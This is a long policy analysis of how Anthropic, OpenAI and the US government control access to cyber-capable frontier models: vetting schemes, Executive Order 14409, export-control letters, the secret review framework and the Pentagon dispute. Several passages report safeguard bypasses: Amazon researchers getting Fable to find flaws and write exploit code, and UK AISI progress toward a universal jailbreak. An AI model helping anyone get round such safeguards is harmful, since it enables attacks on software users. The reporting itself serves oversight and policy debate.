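| How access ends | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | OpenAI can suspend or end it at its sole discretion, without a refund | OpenAI has the same power in its biology scheme for ordinary models |
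| After a refusal | No formal appeal in the published rules; the applicant can reapply after seven days | No formal appeal in the published rules; the applicant can contact support | The decision notice gives any next step; the applicant can contact support or reapply |

The companies check applicants far more closely than they let applicants check them. A customer that gives OpenAI false information breaks its contract, and one that breaks the security programme's terms must cover OpenAI's costs from any resulting third-party claims. But OpenAI can take "any action it deems necessary" to protect its services or its business, which is a wider power than safety alone would require.

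Support staff may not be able to help much after a refusal. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check, then being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same researcher immediately. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, and a software bug may explain it, but it suggests that the two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same applicant without giving a reason.

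### Safety and the other explanations

Anthropic and OpenAI say they restrict these models because criminals and hostile states could use them. But a company might also limit access because it has too few computers, wants to charge high prices, fears that rivals will copy the model, or hopes to gain a commercial advantage.

Comparing Fable and Mythos helps test some of these explanations. The two versions were priced the same in June, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and they are priced the same today, at $8 and $40. Because they are the same underlying model, they should also need about the same computing power. So neither a shortage of computing power nor a wish for higher prices can explain why anyone may buy Fable while only vetted customers may buy Mythos. The two versions differ in their safeguards, which is good evidence that fear of misuse now decides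 who gets Mythos.

The evidence about April is weaker, because there was no public version to compare. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, so it may have been expensive to run. By June, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks at first and said that subscribers would then have to pay extra until it had more capacity. A general release of Mythos Preview in April would probably have faced the same shortage.

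But a company that is short of computers doesn't have to vet its customers. It can raise prices, set usage limits or make people wait, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. And a company that mainly wants quick revenue doesn't usually give away $100 million in credits. The gift probably cost Anthropic less than that, because it sets the price of its own tokens, and it also gave large companies a reason to build their security work around a model they would later pay for.

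Protection from copying is harder to separate from safety. Rivals have far fewer chances to collect a model's answers when it has 50 customers than when it has millions. Anthropic treats this kind of copying, called distillation, as a danger to the public because someone could release a copy without safeguards, but a copy would also take customers from Anthropic. Both motives may have mattered in April. They explain less now, because Fable is on general sale and Anthropic relies on classifiers to detect copying.

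Axios argued that selective access gives both companies "the best of both worlds", because they can make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers. Glasswing's expansion came a day after Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a possible stock-market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). That timing fits Axios's view but proves little. The choice of launch partners is also inconclusive. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are investors in Anthropic, and the first three sell its models through their cloud services, but their products are so widely used that almost any list based on safety would include them.

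OpenAI's conduct also fits the safety explanation fairly well. It at first gave fewer customers access to the model it rated most dangerous, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned in June that buying a contract would not guarantee access to its specialised model. OpenAI has since announced a $1 billion commitment to a programme that includes subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services. Like Anthropic's credits, the subsidies could win future customers as well as protect hospitals and water systems.

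Commercial pressure may do more to widen access than to restrict it. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". It went ahead even though UK AISI, in a brief test, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic argued that nobody can rule out such methods completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

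The clearest conflict of interest is over security products. A company with access to Mythos may use it on its own systems, but needs separate approval to use it in each product or service it sells. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. It also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Safety is a plausible reason for these restrictions, because Anthropic can supervise its own product more closely than someone else's. But they also let Anthropic decide which competitors may build on its best security model, and on what terms.

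This dependence would remain even if the companies had good motives. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn that defenders "cannot safely depend on a small number of frontier providers", for reasons of cost, access and independence. They recommend combining frontier models with open-weight ones and older testing tools. A security team that did this could still do some of its work if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew its access.

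## How the US government influences who gets a model early

The US government had been testing unreleased frontier models for nearly two years, under agreements with their developers, before it had any say in who else could use them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five.

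The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, described the terms in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

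The announcement gives no minimum time for testing and mentions no power to delay a release. CAISI could study a model and suggest improvements, but the developer still decided when to release it and to whom, though that began to change in June.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected that draft because he thought it might stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

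The main provisions are in Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3(a) tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, that measures how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model has passed the threshold without learning where the threshold is. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

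Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for the developer's secrets. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Many accounts, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead describe them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long partners can have a model to themselves, or set terms for anyone else's access. A developer and the government could therefore keep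 a model among chosen partners indefinitely.

Developers usually have a strong reason not to do this, because they want to sell to everyone. The lack of a time limit matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, which both the developer and the government might prefer to restrict.

Other parts of the order would widen access. Section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Most of these organizations would not have met Anthropic's original test for Project Glasswing. But CISA may struggle to help them, because the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

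Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't use Section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that officials leave off the partner list can't sue on the basis of the order alone.

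The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how much pressure the government could apply under a different law.

### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House, although Amazon is an investor in Anthropic.

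The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models. American citizens could legally have kept using them, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately.

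Anthropic disputed that the Amazon report showed anything dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

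Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a committee member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could have agreed and still thought the remaining risk too high. But without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell why a partial bypass justified such a broad restriction three days after launch.

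Officials restored access to Anthropic's models in stages. On June 26 a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for several days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody outside Anthropic could use the safer one. This makes sense only if officials trusted the chosen users more than the safeguards.

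The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the first letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, although it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for its current and future models, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

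After the shutdown, Anthropic also promised in writing to give the government more early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security. It would provide the safeguards for testing, assign technical staff to help, and set aside computing power for government research. The executive order had invited this kind of cooperation but did not require it.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

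The June 12 letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

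BIS can send this kind of notice, called an "is-informed" letter, privately to a single company. BIS doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. Kessler confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

The government's case is weakest in claiming that a foreigner who uses a model receives an export, because customers never receive the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export if the provider didn't transfer technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers think the bureau lacks it now.

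Another problem with the second power is that it concerns particular countries, while the letter cut off access for every foreign national on the same terms, whether a Canadian accountant or a Russian intelligence officer.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. The government's best argument is probably that access might amount to a transfer of technology if it lets a foreign company distil the model, which means copying its abilities by training another model on its answers. But the essay points out that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that computers run, as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't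 make access one either.

The government has a better case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because access to the weights probably counts as a release of technology, according to the essay. But that would have justified a much narrower order.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department lifted the controls the company was challenging, but Lutnick had reserved the right to use the disputed power again.

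### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without a formal order. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked the company to release it in stages, according to Quartz (2026).

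OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day the government let some organisations return to Mythos 5. Only about 20 companies could use it at first. The limit covered all three versions, from Luna, the cheapest, to Sol, the most powerful. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

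In public, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*). Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer. A company can share a list without giving anyone a veto over it, so the two accounts differ on how much control the government had. Altman's is more convincing, since he had little reason to exaggerate that control to his own staff.

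The government needed no legal authority to make a request, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI made the decision while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI rated Sol below its own "critical" level of hacking ability and thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limit because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability". It apparently thought refusing would make a general release slower or less certain.

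CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI had scheduled for the next day. The limited release had lasted about two weeks.

A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

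### The trusted-partner list

On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that members of both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again said participation was voluntary.

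CNBC's sources were anonymous, but their account fits what the companies had said. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic also reviews applications for the top tier of its security programme jointly with the government. Officials probably don't approve every Mythos user today, though, because Anthropic describes no such review for the lower tiers.

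*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by early August about 100 organisations had access through the government's process, but that officials had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues that this amounts to industrial policy without accountability. A bank that gets a model before its competitor has an advantage, whatever the government's reason for choosing that bank.

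Companies wanted to join but didn't know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government. Just Security reports that another firm, A&O Shearman, advised companies to approach agencies "proactively". Companies that had lobbied Anthropic in the spring now had a reason to lobby officials too. Lobbying officials is easier for a large company with lawyers in Washington than for a small security firm.

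### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the White House met with technology companies to discuss it. The White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

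The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, POLITICO, August 5, 2026). This could spare small developers a review designed for the largest companies. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a review before release is the only chance to catch a serious problem. The exemption is reasonable if cheaper models are also much weaker at hacking. That depends on how the framework defines "lower-cost", and outsiders can't read the definition.

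*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, which gave them little chance to influence the rules. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. The secrecy helps large developers even if the rules are fair, because a company that knows what will trigger a review can plan its training and release dates around it, while a newcomer has to guess.

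De Mooy suggests that the government could publish the threshold and keep its tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They set public limits, such as on the length of encryption keys, so that companies know when they need permission, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified.

The public may also be learning less about what CAISI finds, just as the government learns more about new models. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy.

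The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner notes that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

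The secrecy makes it hard to tell how the government handled the models released that autumn. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its first outside organisations two days later. Both companies had their own safety reasons for limiting access, so they may have done so without a request from officials. Officials may also have been involved in the general release of Fable 5.1, since they could have finished reviewing it beforehand.

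### Whether this is licensing in practice

In an ordinary licensing system, a company can't legally release a product without permission. Anthropic was almost in that position for 18 days in June, because the June 12 letter required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI faced no such requirement, and the executive order doesn't create one. The White House is right that the United States doesn't have licensing, if licensing means a general legal duty to get approval.

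But Kessler's testimony makes the White House's position harder to defend. Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. His answer suggests that companies could face consequences for declining to take part in a voluntary process.

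The threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. A developer that expects to win in court might still prefer to cooperate, because a lawsuit could last far longer than a two-week delay. Anthropic lost access to its newest products within hours of receiving a letter. It complied even though it thought the government was wrong. Two weeks later, OpenAI also accepted limits it disliked.

The threat may weaken if developers learn to check nationality. Export controls stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A company that could check might keep its domestic customers, but it would still lose its foreign ones and might have to bar some of its own engineers from using the model.

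Critics on the left have made the fullest case that this is licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Adam Conner wrote both this and the October article on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent judgements. Conner mainly fears political abuse. With a secret list, the administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

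Conner's example is hypothetical, but some suspicion is understandable because the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June 12 letter, according to the Brennan Center. Published criteria and written reasons would make such a denial much easier to check. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, made a similar complaint about the choice of GPT-5.6 customers: "No law. No process. No oversight."

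Critics on the right also worry about political abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued before Trump signed the order that any regulatory choke point would inevitably become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. It preferred that developers voluntarily give CAISI their most capable new models a few weeks before release. As written, the executive order is fairly close to this, but the government has since shown what it may do to a company when it isn't satisfied.

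On this evidence, the government operated a form of licensing in June and early July, through a legal order to Anthropic and pressure on OpenAI. It is less clear whether a standing system exists now. The framework might contain firm deadlines and a real right to refuse, or it might only record what officials improvised in the summer. Those improvised arrangements were in one way worse for companies than formal licensing, which normally comes with published standards and some way to appeal.

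### The case for a short government preview

Many of these critics accept that the government has good reason to see some models early. According to DW, US officials worry that a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could help foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China. With a few weeks' notice, agencies could fix their own systems and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals before attackers had the same tool. De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

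A preview need not delay a model's public release much. Developers already keep new models to themselves for weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If the government tests a model during that time, most or all of a 30-day review can take place before the model would have been released anyway. The review causes more delay if it begins only when the model is ready for sale, or if officials keep raising new questions. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after 30 days.

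Keeping a model among partners for long is harder to justify. At first everyone can benefit from the partners' fixes to widely used software. But a small hospital also has flaws in its own systems that no partner will find, and attackers may get an equally good model from another developer, perhaps one that publishes its weights. Once they do, the restriction mainly holds back defenders who aren't on the list. The executive order sets no date by which officials and developers must consider whether that has happened.

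## Government agencies as users of advanced AI

Some officials test new models before release, but most civil servants get them later than the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026. By August 4, agencies could use it for government work through a version of ChatGPT that had passed the government's security review, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

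### How agencies buy models

An agency usually needs a contract and a security authorisation before its staff can use a commercial model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, negotiates government-wide contract terms through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to each federal agency for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). The earlier contract price was $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users could pay $1 instead of $191,000. Anthropic announced an agreement with GSA the same month.

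The security authorisation comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks a cloud service centrally so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the check. Claude passed at the highest level for unclassified work in June 2025. Classified work takes longer to arrange. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, mostly through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

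The version an agency buys also matters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

Agencies can get an unreleased model most quickly by dealing directly with its developer. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company had access, and later gave access to government partners. In April 2026, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that the NSA and NASA had started deploying it.

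### What a near-free offer buys

The $1 deal with OpenAI ended on September 30, 2026, and its replacement runs until the end of 2028. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), agencies pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and get 50% off usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same terms.

OpenAI has dropped the fixed charge and kept the one that rises with use. More than a million government employees already have ChatGPT, and about 23 million people are now eligible. OpenAI will also train them. A GSA official said the first deals let agencies try AI before a lengthy purchase, and called paying by use "the next logical step". This is how a free trial is meant to work, and OpenAI will be in a strong position when the discount ends. GSA counts about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements, but that figure is probably too high if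 it assumes agencies would have bought as much at full price.

Agencies can leave at no cost under the contract because it requires no minimum spending. How hard it is in practice depends on what they have built. Some evidence comes from February 2026, when President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But the Defense Department allowed itself 180 days, and trade associations told a court that contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. An agency can apparently drop a chat assistant within days but needs months to remove a model from other software. OpenAI's offer covers both kinds of use.

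The agreement doesn't include unreleased models, but it makes less restricted ones easier to get. OpenAI will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, the security tier without its outside filters, at half price. Agencies must still request the specially trained models in Daybreak Red and pay full price for them. A town that runs its own water system can now get a capable security model, but it will need someone who knows how to use it.

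### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, about six weeks before the reports that the NSA was using Mythos. The 180-day phase-out could explain why the agency kept older Anthropic products, but not why it adopted a new one. Government lawyers gave the district court no evidence to explain the contradiction. Perhaps the NSA found Mythos too useful to do without.

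On August 27 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the deputy director didn't name the companies taking part.

A tester gives a model tasks to find out what it can do and how dangerous it might be, whereas an agency that uses a model in operations acts on its work. For example, the agency might use it to read foreign intelligence or break into a foreign network. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department already allowed both of these operational uses in January 2026.

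Testing AI models and using them are hard to separate at the NSA. Its director decides which models pass the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409, and the agency also does its own hacking. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the NSA also learns that it could use the model to do so. A developer that hands over a model for testing would therefore want written limits on other uses. Outsiders can't tell whether such limits exist because the testing framework is secret.

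### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had always barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider rollout of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

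Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24 Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label would mean Claude was a danger to national security, yet forcing Anthropic to supply it would imply that it was essential.

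Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump issued his order to all agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

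Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the label. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

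### The court rulings

The department relied on two laws. According to Lawfare, only one use of either law against a supplier had been publicly reported before 2026. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the department's use of the two laws in different courts.

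In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, and had dropped its argument that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems. Its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

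On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the department and upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic might be unable to turn Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department needs new versions. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

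Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it therefore covers only deliberate, deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the main conflict is over why the department acted. The timing doesn't settle that question, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised it in the same public statement. Lin's explanation better fits what officials wrote. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk.

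Another weakness in the majority's reasoning about training is that every developer shapes its models this way. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Secretary could exclude any of them. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

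The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case. For now, the department and its contractors must keep Claude out of military systems. Civilian agencies can use it again but can't be forced to buy it.

### Who can refuse a use

Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell to the government and that the government may buy elsewhere. They disagree about a company that wants to sell with conditions.

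The department's best argument is that the government, not a company, should make military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the department call them in real time to ask for an exception. No commander could rely on a model on those terms. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits.

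Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. This is convincing for autonomous weapons, where the company is like a manufacturer warning that a part will break under a certain load. It is less convincing for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it worried more that AI would make surveillance too effective for existing law to control. That is a political judgement, and the department can reasonably answer that Congress should make it.

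Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the department. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. That reasoning justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, but not Hegseth's first announcement, which barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

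Anthropic's refusal had limited practical force. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, because it can't technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon uses Claude. OpenAI also announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A supplier can prohibit a use of its own model by contract, but only a law could prohibit that use for all models.

### Purchasing as a means of control

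Executive Order 14409 makes early government access to new models voluntary. Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can make this access compulsory through its purchasing rules, without creating a licence.

Congress could do this openly. It already requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and many suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate government version. The White House could also act through purchasing policy. After a 2025 order against "woke AI", the Energy Department required contractors to comply with the administration's AI principles to win contracts and get paid, and applied this to subcontractors at every level.

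The least visible way is through individual contracts. An official comparing bids could score a developer higher if it had let the government test its model. Testing would remain optional, but a company that declined might keep losing to rivals, and a later contract could require it of every bidder. FedRAMP developed in a similar way: it began as guidance, became a practical necessity, and then became law.

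Agencies would have reason to favour tested models even without being told to, because few can assess a frontier model themselves and no official wants to have chosen one that causes a serious security incident. Developers that never sell to the government could also face pressure to have their models tested. A contractor that makes false promises about its product can face penalties, so it will demand assurances from the supplier of any model the product uses.

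Like De Mooy, Tillipman would keep the tests secret but make the standard public, because a company could otherwise lose government business over a threshold it has never seen. Under her proposal, CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside testers would apply it, and the NSA would supply its knowledge of threats in a classified annex.

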